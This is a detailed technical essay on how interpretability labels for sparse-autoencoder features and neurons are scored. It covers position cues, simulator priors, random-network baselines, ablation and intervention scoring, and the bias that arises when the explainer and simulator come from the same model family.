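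The 83% probably has more to do with cropping than with the prior. All of the snippets came from the cued set, in which the peak nearly always falls in the centre. Always picking the centre token scores 0.732 there, well above even the encoder trained with labels. That encoder's score fell by 63%, to 0.193, on the natural windows. Chen measured the version without labels only on the cued snippets, so we can't tell how much of its 0.438 came from position and how much from the words.

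### Did the cues change the ranking of features?

Removing the position cue lowered Jev's average score from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's stored snippets to 0.331 on the natural windows, and its score fell for 44 of the 49 features. Scores from different pipelines may therefore not be directly comparable.

Many researchers care more about which features have the better labels, and on that question the evidence goes against the more worrying reading of Chen's results. Jev's scores on the stored snippets and on the natural windows had a rank correlation of 0.732, so features that did well on one set tended to do well on the other. Before running the analysis, Chen had decided to report harm only if the stored-snippet scores correlated more strongly with the centre rule than with the natural-window scores. Their rank correlation with the centre rule was 0.512, so the test didn't show harm.

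On artificial rankings that mixed the centre rule with the natural-window scores, the test detected harm reliably only once the centre rule had a weight of about 0.7, so it could have missed a smaller distortion. The agreement of 0.732 is also lower than the roughly 0.9 between two halves of the same set, so something about the change of texts altered the order a little.

It is also uncertain whether the centre cue caused the drop in scores. Four fifths of the stored snippets activate the feature, compared with half of the natural windows, and the snippets are much shorter. Length alone seems an unlikely cause, because Jev still scored 0.476 when Chen joined snippets into passages of about 74 tokens, though each piece kept a position cue at its centre. Together, these results suggest that the absolute scores are suspect and the rankings somewhat more reliable, at least for this one SAE and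 scorer.

### When the simulator already knows the answer

The rule that picks the ninth token would work equally well on text in an unreadable language, because the cue comes from the pipeline and can be removed by building the items better. A prior comes from the simulator's own training, so it would remain even if the texts were perfectly random samples.

Research on classifiers shows how much such knowledge can help a simulator. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, which sort texts into categories. Simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone predict a model's behaviour, and simulation scoring applies the same idea to a single feature. The six collections of text included film reviews sorted into positive and negative, biographies sorted by profession, and comments sorted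 by emotion. Depending on the prompt, the simulator also received examples of the classifier's answers and one of three kinds of explanation: lists of concepts that mattered to the classifier, words that influenced particular decisions, or reasons written in prose.

With the barest prompt, which contained only the task and the names of the classes, the simulators still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The researchers had balanced the test so that the classifier was wrong about half of the texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would score 0.5. To reach 0.7, a simulator must also reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7) without having seen any of the classifier's outputs. The likely reason is that some texts mislead most readers or have a doubtful official answer, and two models that learned from human writing interpret them the same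 way.

On film reviews from the website IMDB, the simulators solved the task themselves. With no examples of the classifier's behaviour, their predictions matched the correct sentiment more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier's output only about half the time, which is what pure task-solving would produce on a balanced test. When Poché and colleagues told one simulator to imitate the classifier even where it would disagree, its scores generally fell.

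Explanations added little to the simulators' scores. Lists of concepts were the most helpful kind of explanation for Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4, and generally raised their scores by one to three percentage points. Prose reasons didn't reliably help any of the three. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, usually did worse with an explanation than without one.

In some cases, the quality of the explanation seemed to matter little. For the class "dentist", one method listed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" among the concepts in favour, while another listed scholarship and professors as evidence against. Both methods had the same average score, 0.712, on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. Explanations helped most clearly in distinguishing similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators' unaided guesses were worse and left more room for improvement.

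Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 come from different companies, yet they agreed with one another on about 85% of their predictions. Their average scores, which measure agreement with the classifier, were mostly between 0.64 and 0.68. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the test deliberately included extra classifier errors, which lowered the scores. But on these texts, the simulators agreed with one another more than with the classifier they were supposed to predict, so their agreement would be poor evidence that any of them had captured how the classifier behaves.

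Poché and colleagues hypothesize that the simulators solved the task themselves, but note that their results don't establish that the simulators ignored the explanations. None of the simulators had more than 15 billion parameters or used step-by-step reasoning, and they had almost certainly been trained on these kinds of text. A larger model might follow explanations better, or it might equally be better at solving the task without them.

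### Why a feature is harder to guess than a class

A classifier does a task that people already understand. Given the words "positive" and "negative", any competent reader can classify a film review, and the classifier learned from people's answers. SAE features have no such familiar task, and one paragraph can activate hundreds of them, each on different words. Without a label, the simulator can't know which one to predict, so at best it can predict what features do on average. The near-zero scores with shuffled labels suggest that this general knowledge doesn't help Jev or Llama-3.1-8B much. Chen didn't test any current closed language model as a simulator, and a much stronger one might guess better.

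The comparison with classifiers is closer when the class names are hidden. One version of the classifier test replaces them with "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on, to stop simulators from solving the task directly. Poché and colleagues then added an explanation that only gave the real names, such as "surgeon" for Class_0, and deliberately contained nothing about how the classifier behaves. It outscored every real explanation method, beating the best of them by 0.022 and no explanation by 0.138. When the class names were visible, adding it raised the score by only 0.002.

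The empty explanation worked by indicating which of the simulator's own concepts to apply. A feature label does much the same. The feature is as anonymous as Class_0 until the simulator receives a label such as "names of months", which lets it use everything it has already learned about months.

This is legitimate for a feature, because the researcher doesn't know in advance that the feature has anything to do with months, and a label's main purpose is to name the concept. But the winning explanation of Class_0 omitted where the classifier departs from the ordinary meaning of "surgeon". A feature label can score well with the same omission, because the simulator uses the label and then fills in most of the detail from its prior.

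The gap between 0.331 and 0.013 therefore shows only that the real labels name roughly the right concept. Swapping labels between closely related features, such as two that both respond to dates, could test whether the labels also get the details right.

A similar doubt applies to models that translate another model's activations directly into words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that strong performance on a commonly used test is possible without access to the target model's internals. The descriptions often reflected the describing model's own knowledge of the world, and in controlled tests they could fail when that knowledge differed from the target model's. The paper proposes testing such methods on knowledge that only the target model has, such as knowledge added by further training.

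### Explanations that do help prediction

Simulators can make good use of an explanation if it contains something they couldn't have guessed. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark, showed this with an artificial model whose answers came from a simple formula with random weights, about which GPT-4 had no useful prior. When GPT-4 predicted the answers without an explanation, its error was 0.54, measured as the statistical distance between predicted and true probabilities. A vague but accurate description of the formula reduced the error to 0.30, and the weights themselves reduced it to 0.16.

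With real language models, however, none of the explanation methods that Mills and colleagues tested did better on average than the control without explanations. They had avoided questions with objective answers, so that general knowledge couldn't substitute for knowledge of the model. GPT-4 had already shown that it could use a good explanation, so the explanations were probably part of the problem.

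More recent models have produced better explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer about a similar case that differed in at most two details, once with the explanation and once without. They saw the model's original answer both times.

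Explanations helped for every one of the 18. For GPT-5.2, the predictors' average accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%. Mayne and colleagues express the improvement as a share of what was possible:

$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

GPT-5.2's explanations closed about 35% of the gap between the baseline and perfect prediction. Across all the models, the figure ranged from 11% to 37%. Unlike a raw simulation score, this measure subtracts what the predictors could get right without the explanations.

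This study probably found larger gains than the work on classifiers for several reasons. A few facts about a patient don't settle the diagnosis, so the predictor can't work out the right answer and assume the model did the same. The explanation also concerns a case very close to the one being predicted. And it may state the criterion directly, for example that the patient's age was decisive, whereas a list of concepts leaves the simulator to work out how they combine.

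Shared expectations seem to account for much of the gain even here. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer but came from a different family, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. The second model had no access to how the first had reached its decision. Its explanations closed 31.7% of the gap for the GPT-5 models, compared with 35.9% for the models' own explanations, and 33.2% compared with 35.0% for Google's Gemma 3 models. Across five families, the substitutes recovered roughly 88% to 95% of the benefit.

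The rest of the benefit, between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, was statistically clear in every family, and the researchers take it as a sign that models know something about their own decisions that an outsider doesn't. The size of the substitutes' share has more than one possible cause. Different models may decide such cases in similar ways, which would make an outsider's explanation largely correct. Predictors without an explanation also often predicted that the model would change its answer when it didn't, and having one reduced that error by between a third and a half.

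In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 cited a principle of not intervening to justify letting a car continue straight ahead, then chose to swerve when the genders of the people involved were reversed. The predictors had assumed it would follow its stated principle.

Explanations help better predictors less. Qwen3-32B was right 65.0% of the time without explanations and 76.9% with them, whereas Gemini 3 Flash went from 79.4% to 84.2%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found the same pattern with yes/no questions about general knowledge, where explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15. Explanations also helped human participants. A high score from a strong simulator could therefore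 depend less on the explanation than the same score from a weak one, and only a baseline without the explanation would show this.

The substitution test has a close counterpart for features, in which an explainer would write labels from the top excerpts alone, without the feature's activation at each token. If these labels scored nearly as well as ordinary ones, the activations would be contributing little, and most of the score would reflect what the excerpts suggest to any reader.

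## Do high scores show that a label describes what the model computes?

A high simulation score is evidence that a label predicts when a feature is active, but not that it describes what the feature does. A feature's activation depends on the text so far, and the activation changes which words the model is likely to produce next. Simulation, detection and fuzzing compare a label only with the activation, so a label could score perfectly on all three without describing this effect on the output.

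*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but makes the model write about war when amplified. The feature seems to promote phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The label "business competition" might get a high simulation score, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to steer the model's output by turning the feature up or down.

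A well-labelled feature also may not reflect anything the model learned. Researchers can train an SAE on the activations of a network with random weights and label the resulting features. If these labels score as well as labels for a trained network, a good score isn't evidence that training produced the feature.

### Features of random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this comparison on the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the ordinary trained models and on three random versions of each:

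- a model with Gaussian noise in place of every weight matrix, matched to the mean and variance of the original weights
- a model with the same kind of noise everywhere except in its embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and the corresponding weights at the output
- the original Pythia model as it stood before its first training step

They also added a control that should have no features worth labelling. It kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. The word "vegetables", for example, would have a different vector each time, so no feature could respond to it consistently.

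Llama-3.1-70B wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE and then judged the fuzzing items. The score was the probability that it rated a random correctly marked text above a random incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation scores across 800 labels, so the result probably applies to simulation too, although Heap and colleagues didn't test that.

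For Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained model and the random ones overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection results were similar. The pattern held for SAEs of other sizes and, on two of the models, for SAEs trained on ten times as much text. On Pythia-1B, even a very small SAE got similar fuzzing scores, although it differed clearly from the standard one in how well it reconstructed the activations.

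The control also helps address the earlier concern that formatting cues make fuzzing items easy to guess. If the judge had relied on such cues, the control's labels should also have scored above chance, unless the control's items lacked those cues.

### Mostly single tokens

Heap and colleagues expected the random models to have simpler features, and they measured this with entropy. Let $p_t$ be the share of a feature's total activation, over its strongest examples, that falls on token $t$. The entropy is

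$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t .$$

It is zero if the feature fires on only one token, and it grows as the activation spreads over more of them. For four versions of Pythia-6.9B, the study gives full details of 16 randomly chosen features, two from each of eight layers. Averaging the published figures gives:

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Mean entropy | Mean fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.33 | 0.85 |
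| Random, with trained embeddings | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Random, including embeddings | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Noise control | 0.54 | 0.49 |

The pattern in this small sample of sixteen features also holds in the full data. The random models' features score as well as the trained model's, and most of them fire on one or a few tokens. Entropy rises from the early layers to the late ones in the trained model, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but not in the random models.

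Entropy and score together distinguish the models better than either does alone. Among random features, the ones that fire on more tokens tend to have worse labels. The trained model also has features that fire on many tokens and still score well. One of them, with an entropy of 0.41, has the label "numbers often used as identifiers, counters, or other reference values" and scores 0.957.

It may seem odd that a random network has describable features at all. Suppose the vector at some layer is $x=Dz$, where $z$ is a list of numbers that are nearly all zero, one for each word or concept, and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

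$$Wx=(WD)z .$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse list $z$ is the same, so an SAE may still recover it. Real networks also contain non-linear steps. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random layers preserve this structure and some evidence that they strengthen it. They did not determine which effect matters more in a transformer.

### An earlier result in the other direction

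Two years earlier, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted features from a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*. According to Heap and colleagues, automated scores in that work distinguished the trained network from a random one quite well.

Heap and colleagues say the likely reason is model size. Their random models also scored relatively low when the model was small, such as Pythia-70M, and the gap narrowed in larger models. This is plausible, but they didn't test a one-layer model, and the two studies differ in more than size. If they are right, the score has become less informative as researchers have moved to larger models.

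The kind of data may matter too. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from ones with random weights. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case, because a word like "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, so a feature that merely detects the word looks like it represents a concept. A useful idea in chess, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare and doesn't correspond to a single token.

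### Did shared priors produce the high scores?

If a score of 0.9 is about as common among features of random networks as among features of trained ones, then a 0.9 is no evidence either way about whether training produced the feature. This seriously limits what the score can show, but it is a different problem from wrong labels getting high scores.

Many of the labels for random networks are correct. In one random model, a feature fires on the word "vegetables", and a label naming that word scores 0.960. Another fires on the ampersand, and its label scores 1.000. A person would have written much the same labels, and the scores accurately measure how well the labels predict the features' activations.

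The scores do distinguish trained SAEs from random ones. Paulo and colleagues applied an SAE with random weights to a trained model and got a median fuzzing score of 0.55, compared with 0.76 for a trained SAE and 0.51 for random labels. A trained SAE finds patterns that a short label can describe, whether the network learned them or passed them along from its input.

Some individual labels in Heap and colleagues' appendix do seem to reflect a prior, though. In the random model with trained embeddings, one feature has the label "references to physical body parts or objects held in the hand". All five examples shown contain the word "hand", but three use it in the phrase "on the other hand", where it doesn't refer to a body part. The label still scores 0.917. Llama apparently described the word's usual meaning and then, when acting as the judge, accepted the marked word as a good enough match.

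A feature that fires on "circuit" is an even clearer example. Its label describes technical terms, often for electronic components, and scores 0.841. This network had random embeddings, so at the input "circuit" was no more similar to "transistor" than to "Tuesday". There is no obvious reason for the feature to fire on other electronic terms, but a simulator given this label would predict that it does. This error lowers the score only slightly if the scored texts rarely contain such terms.

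These two cases fit the pattern in which the expected concept coincides with the real trigger on the scored texts. They don't show how common the pattern is, and Heap and colleagues weren't looking for it. Random networks would be a good place to look, because any label that groups words by meaning is suspect when the embeddings are random.

Other labels in the appendix have high scores that are harder to explain. One describes "polite expressions of gratitude" and scores 0.946, but the feature's five examples all contain the fragment "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir". A shared prior can't easily account for this, because a label about gratitude gives no reason to predict activity on "couple". The feature may have other triggers that the examples don't include, or the appendix may pair the wrong label with the feature.

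### OpenAI's ablation scoring

Researchers can make a score reflect a feature's effect by changing the feature's activation in the subject model and observing what happens to the output. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2023 with ablation scoring. They replaced a neuron's true activations in GPT-2 XL with the ones the simulator had predicted. If the label was good, the model's output should hardly change.

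Atkinson and Feucht give the formula as

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathrm{AvgJSD}(m(x,n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x))\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathrm{AvgJSD}(m(x,n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x))\bigr]} .$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's next-token probabilities at each position in text $x$. The numerator uses the simulated activations $s(x)$ for neuron $n$, and the denominator uses the neuron's average activation $\mu$ at every token. AvgJSD is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the average activation shifts the output by 0.010 and the simulated activations shift it by 0.004, the score is 0.6. The score is 1 for a perfect simulation and 0 for one no better than the average activation.

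In this score, unlike in a correlation, a mistake matters only where the neuron affects the output. The size of the predictions also matters, not just their pattern, so doubling every correct prediction would usually lower the score.

OpenAI mostly used the correlation because the ablation score took a lot of compute and the correlation was a reasonable stand-in for it. The agreement between the two scores is some assurance that the labels predict activations, but it is little evidence of what the neurons do. If a simulator given the label "names of months" predicts a neuron's activations perfectly, the ablation score is 1 whether the neuron helps the model produce a year, a comma or nothing in particular, because the label doesn't have to describe the neuron's effect on the output. This may be why the two scores agreed even though Huang and colleagues, intervening on the same model's neurons,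 found that the most confident labels had "little to no causal efficacy".

Ablation scoring still uses the simulator's predictions, so it is no better than correlation scoring at detecting a label that is too broad, such as "the word 'stop'".

### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues instead asked whether a label describes how the feature changes the text the model writes. They took texts that activate a feature and cut each off at the first active token. The subject model, Gemma 2 9B, continued each text by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified.

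The labels for this test also came from the output. The explainer, Llama-3.1 8B, received ten texts along with the next tokens that the intervention had made more likely, and wrote a short description such as "numbers". Another run of Llama-3.1 8B then received the continuations of 30 other texts. The researchers added a sentence of the form "the above passage contains an amplified amount of" after each continuation and recorded the probability that Llama assigned to the label as the sentence's ending.

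If $z$ is the label, $i$ a continuation with the intervention and $g$ one without it, the score is the average over texts of

$$\log p(z\mid i)-\log p(z\mid g).$$

Suppose Llama gives the label a probability of 1 in 1,000 after the normal continuation and 1 in 100 after the amplified one. The natural log of the probability then rises by about 2.3. A very strong intervention could make the model repeat one word forever, which would be trivial to label, so Paulo and colleagues compared features at equal strength, measured by how far the intervention moved the model's next-token probabilities.

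Features from a trained SAE scored clearly higher than features from a random SAE, and higher than trained features with shuffled labels. Scores were also higher in later layers, probably because those are closer to the output. The texts that activated one feature in layer 32 had no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6, but amplifying it made the model produce words related to reputation.

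In that layer, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. The two scores graded different labels, since the fuzzing labels came from activating texts and the intervention labels came from changes in the output. The correlation therefore means that features with triggers that are hard to describe had a slight tendency to have effects that are easier to describe. It is not evidence that labels which predict activations well describe effects badly.

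The formula removes one route by which a model's expectations could raise the score. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(z\mid i)=\log p(i\mid z)+\log p(z)-\log p(i),$$

and the term $\log p(z)$ is the same for both continuations, so it cancels in the subtraction. A label gains nothing just because Llama finds it a likely phrase. (A language model's probabilities follow Bayes' rule only approximately, so the cancellation isn't exact.)

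The remaining term, $p(i\mid z)$, represents Llama's estimate of how well the amplified text fits the label. Llama's expectations can still affect this estimate, and Llama also wrote the label. If a feature promotes only the words "trusted" and "respected", Llama may label the effect "reputation" and then assign that label a high probability whenever either word appears. The test doesn't check whether the feature also promotes "notorious".

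### Descriptions based on the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two cheaper ways to find out what a feature promotes. Vocabulary projection needs no text at all. It multiplies the feature's direction $v_f$ by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its last internal vector into one number per token:

$$w=W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f).$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling step the model applies just before this. The feature most directly promotes the tokens with the highest values in $w$, and it suppresses those with the lowest. The other method, token change, sets the feature to a high value while the model reads 32 short texts, and records which tokens become more or less likely on average. In both cases, GPT-4o mini turns the list of tokens into a label.

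They tested these labels, and ordinary ones from activating texts, in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five unrelated ones. A label passed if the first five sentences produced a higher average activation. For the output test, the subject model wrote 12 short texts with the feature turned up or down, and did the same for two randomly chosen features. GPT-4o mini then had to pick the set that matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

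Labels tended to do better on the test, input or output, that matched the kind of data they were based on. For SAE features in Gemma-2 2B's residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to, ordinary labels passed the output test for 49% of features, compared with 56.5% for vocabulary projection. In one set of Llama-3.1 8B features, the difference on the output test was within the margin of error (49.6% for ordinary labels and 48.2% for vocabulary projection), but ordinary labels led on the input test by 56.4% to 20.2%. Giving the explainer all three sources of data raised the results for that set to 62.7% on the input test and 51.6% on the output test.

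For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested the Transluce labels, which Choi and colleagues had selected from many candidates by simulation score. These labels passed the input test for 89.8% of neurons, compared with 85.6% for ordinary labels not selected this way. But on the output test, the labels from vocabulary projection and token change still did better than the Transluce labels. Selecting by simulation score seems to have made labels better at describing what activates a neuron, without closing the gap in describing the neuron's effects on the model's output.

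A feature's input label and output label can also both be right and still have little in common. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions that had passed both tests, by hand, for 100 features. They judged 41% of the pairs similar. In 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label, in another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together, and in 13% they had no clear relation. For one feature, the input label was "references to political events and milestones", while the output label was about days, weeks and months.

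These tests rely on language models at least as heavily as simulation does. GPT-4o mini both wrote the labels and judged the output test. For vocabulary projection, it was instructed to ignore noise in the token list and look for "a cohesive theme", which encourages the most familiar reading of a mixed list. In the output test, the alternative sets of texts came from random features, so a roughly right label is usually enough to pick out the right set. For example, if a feature promotes "war" but not "fight" or "dispute", the label "conflict" will still work. The input test has a similar weakness, because Gemini was instructed to make the inactive sentences completely unrelated to the label.

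Human checks partly supported the results. Three graduate students did the output test on 100 features, and a statistical comparison supported using GPT-4o mini in their place. Six students also rated labels directly. They preferred the same kinds of label on each side as the automated tests had, though they rated vocabulary projection somewhat lower for describing effects. These checks make errors peculiar to GPT-4o mini less likely, but they can't rule out errors from priors that the students and the model share.

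Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 "dead" features of Gemma-2 2B, which had never fired on the texts that Neuronpedia used, and tried to activate them with prompts based on their output tokens. They succeeded with 576. Sentences that Gemini wrote from the labels activated only 70 of these, while a start marker followed by one of those output tokens activated 423. The comparison is uneven, since there were 150 sentences and 1,450 token sequences per feature, but for most of the revived features the tokens were a better guide to what activates them than Gemini's reading of the label.

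## Does scoring with a different simulator reduce the bias?

When the same model writes and interprets a label, one precaution is to have a model from another company interpret it instead. This can remove only the advantage the first model has in interpreting its own phrasing, so the benefit depends on how much better models interpret their own labels than other models do.

### The crossed experiment

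The crossing of two explainers with two simulators extends to several families of models, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Each family would label the same features and then simulate activations from every set of labels, on the same texts. Write $r_{fij}$ for the score of feature $f$ when explainer $i$ wrote the label and simulator $j$ read it. A simple model of the scores is

$$r_{fij}=\mu+F_f+E_i+S_j+\delta\,m_{ij}+\varepsilon_{fij}.$$

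Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $F_f$ is how easy the feature is to label, $E_i$ is the quality of the explainer's labels, and $S_j$ is the simulator's skill. The indicator $m_{ij}$ is 1 if the explainer and simulator belong to the same family and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_{fij}$ is the residual. In the interaction term $\delta\,m_{ij}$, $\delta$ is zero if the effects of label quality and simulator skill simply add, and positive if same-family pairs score higher than those effects alone would give.

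The invented scores below are averages over many features.

| Explainer | Simulator A | Simulator B | Simulator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The highest score belongs to a matched pair, A with A, but simulator A also gets the best results from the labels by B and C, so most of its lead is skill. Simulator C does slightly worse with its own labels than with A's, which looks like the opposite of favouritism. Yet all three families have the same advantage with their own labels. The matched pairs average 0.443 and the mixed pairs 0.413. Every explainer and every simulator has equal weight in both averages, so quality and skill cancel out, and the difference of 0.03 is $\delta$. (With two families, $\delta$ is half of what the two-model formula given earlier yields, because that formula adds the two advantages together.)

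The calculation assumes that label quality and simulator skill add, which could give misleading results. Suppose they multiply instead, because better labels help a good simulator more. If A's labels have quality 0.9 and B's 0.7, while A simulates with skill 0.8 and B with skill 0.5, the matched pairs score 0.72 and 0.35 and the mixed pairs 0.45 and 0.56. The calculation gives a $\delta$ of 0.03, although neither model has an advantage on its own labels. A partial remedy is to include a small and a large model from each family. Researchers could then compare a large Llama simulator's scores on labels from a large Llama explainer with its scores on labels from an equally good explainer in another family.

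The experiment wouldn't need to be very large. In a comparison of two simulators on 400 neurons, Chen found a standard error of 0.006 for the average difference, so the standard deviation of the difference across neurons was about 0.12. If differences are equally noisy for other pairs of models, and independent for the two sets of labels, a two-family experiment on 400 neurons would have a good chance of detecting a $\delta$ of 0.012. With 50 features, $\delta$ would have to be about 0.034 for the same chance of detection.

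Chen, van der Ben and colleagues, and Paulo and colleagues each ran only part of this design, and their results don't include an estimate of $\delta$.

### GPT-4's labels with other simulators

OpenAI's 2023 release used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator. For 400 neurons from that release, Chen kept GPT-4's labels and the scored texts and replaced only the simulator.

| Simulator reading GPT-4's labels | Mean score | Neurons on which it beat GPT-4 |
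|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.160 | – |
| Jev | 0.197 | 256 of 400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.125 | 182 of 400 |

GPT-4 came second when it simulated neurons from its own labels. Jev, the commercial model that picks from fixed answer options, scored 0.037 higher on average with the same labels. Llama scored lower than GPT-4 on average, but the split between them on individual neurons was close enough to even that it could be due to chance.

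With Jev as the simulator, scores did not fall, and even an open model with 8 billion parameters reached 78% of GPT-4's average. This is good evidence that GPT-4's scores did not come mainly from priors specific to GPT-4. If they had, switching to a different simulator should have removed most of the score.

It is much weaker evidence about whether a smaller advantage exists. In the terms of the additive model, with G for GPT-4 and J for Jev, the comparison gives

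$$S_G-S_J+\delta=-0.037 .$$

The difference in scores depends on two unknowns, the difference in skill between the simulators and the advantage of the match, $\delta$. If GPT-4 and Jev are equally skilled simulators, $\delta$ is negative and GPT-4 does worse with its own labels. If Jev is better by 0.08, $\delta$ is 0.043, more than a quarter of GPT-4's score. A large difference in skill is possible because Jev came out in September 2026, more than three years after OpenAI's study. The comparison with Llama doesn't separate the two either. GPT-4 scored 0.035 higher than Llama, but a much larger model might do that on skill alone.

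Chen's further checks suggest that "skill" may not be a single quantity. Of Jev's 0.037 lead over GPT-4, 0.027 came from telling active texts from inactive ones and only 0.010 from finding the right tokens within a text. The lead doesn't appear in the rank correlation, which considers only the order of the predictions. Jev averaged 0.074 on that measure and GPT-4 averaged 0.083, a difference that could be due to chance. Jev also reads the whole text before it rates a token, whereas GPT-4 saw only the text before the token. Hiding the later words from Jev on 100 neurons hardly changed its score (0.185 to 0.182), so the extra context probably doesn't explain its lead.

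The answer format mattered more. Chen normally had Jev rate each token on ten levels, from "nothing to do with the description" to the strongest possible instance of it. When Jev could only choose between "the described thing" and "not the described thing", its average fell by 0.019, half of its lead over GPT-4. A crossed experiment would need to use the same format for every simulator, because otherwise one simulator could score higher just because its rating scale was better.

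Jev's training data may include these neurons and their true activations, because OpenAI's release has been public since 2023 and Jev's makers haven't disclosed what they trained it on. Chen couldn't rule this out. If it does include them, part of Jev's lead comes from memorization, and the comparison is even weaker evidence about $\delta$.

To measure $\delta$, another model could label the same 400 neurons, and both GPT-4 and Jev could simulate from the new labels. GPT-4's lead or deficit on those labels would show its skill relative to Jev, and any improvement in its relative position on its own labels would be $\delta$. Jev is a convenient neutral baseline because it doesn't write text, so none of the labels could be its own.

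### Two explainers and one scorer

Van der Ben and colleagues changed the explainer instead of the simulator. They gave Google's Gemini Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same ten strongly activating texts for each feature, with the active tokens highlighted, and used a single model to score both sets of labels.

| Labels by | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 0.740 | 0.672 |
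| GPT-4o mini | 0.753 | 0.709 |

The paper is inconsistent about which model did the scoring, and this affects what these mean simulation scores imply. The main text, the limitations and two detailed passages of the appendix name Gemini Flash, but an overview in the same appendix says that the researchers scored all labels with a "fixed, but different model". Gemini Flash seems much more likely, since the specific descriptions agree with one another and the overview doesn't name an alternative. If Gemini Flash was the scorer, it scored its own labels slightly lower than its competitor's. If a third model did the scoring, the experiment had no matched pair and has no bearing on $\delta$.

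If the simulator was Gemini, the table shows that any advantage from using the same model as explainer and simulator was smaller than GPT-4o mini's advantage in label quality. Length could be one reason for a difference in quality, because GPT-4o mini tended to write longer labels. Limiting labels to ten words lowered both explainers' simulation scores on Apertus but made little difference on Pythia.

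The averages hide a good deal of movement. Van der Ben and colleagues' stability coefficient is

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to lasting differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score as the explainer changes. The simulation values of 0.57 for Pythia and 0.44 for Apertus have wide 95% intervals, 0.36 to 0.73 and 0.25 to 0.62. Together with the published spread of the scores, this implies that changing the explainer shifted a feature's score with a standard deviation of roughly 0.17 on Pythia and 0.23 on Apertus, even though the averages moved by only 0.013 and 0.037.

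Some of those shifts could come from Gemini simulating certain features well from its own phrasing, and others will come from one explainer having described the feature better. A second simulator could distinguish these causes. Gemini's label for a feature is probably better if it scores higher than GPT-4o mini's with both simulators, but if it does so only when Gemini is the simulator, the match between explainer and simulator is the more likely explanation. Detection scores were more consistent under the same change of explainer, with coefficients of 0.75 and 0.85, so a match has less variation to explain.

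A side experiment comes closer to testing the effect of a match directly. To find out whether scores depend on wording, the researchers had Gemini Flash rephrase each label three times. They warn that a paraphraser and a scorer from the same model may share biases that make the scores look too stable, and they repeated the test with GPT-4o mini as the paraphraser. For simulation the coefficient fell from 0.86 to 0.80, as one would expect if Gemini handled its own rewordings better. But the intervals overlap widely, and for detection the coefficient rose from 0.82 to 0.87, so any effect of shared phrasing here is small.

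It is also unclear how the study ran its simulations. Its definition describes a prediction for every token, but the prompt printed in the appendix asks for one number per text. If the researchers used that prompt, the scores measure how well the simulator predicts which texts activate a feature and how strongly, but not which tokens activate it. A match between explainer and simulator might matter more for token-level predictions, where the simulator must predict, for example, whether a feature labeled "legal terms" activates on "the" in "the court".

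### Stronger scorers and larger simulators

Paulo and colleagues compared scorers on the same set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores on average than Llama 70B, while the two models' detection and fuzzing scores had similar distributions. Llama 3.1 70B was their standard explainer, so again a model that didn't write the labels seems to have simulated better than the one that did.

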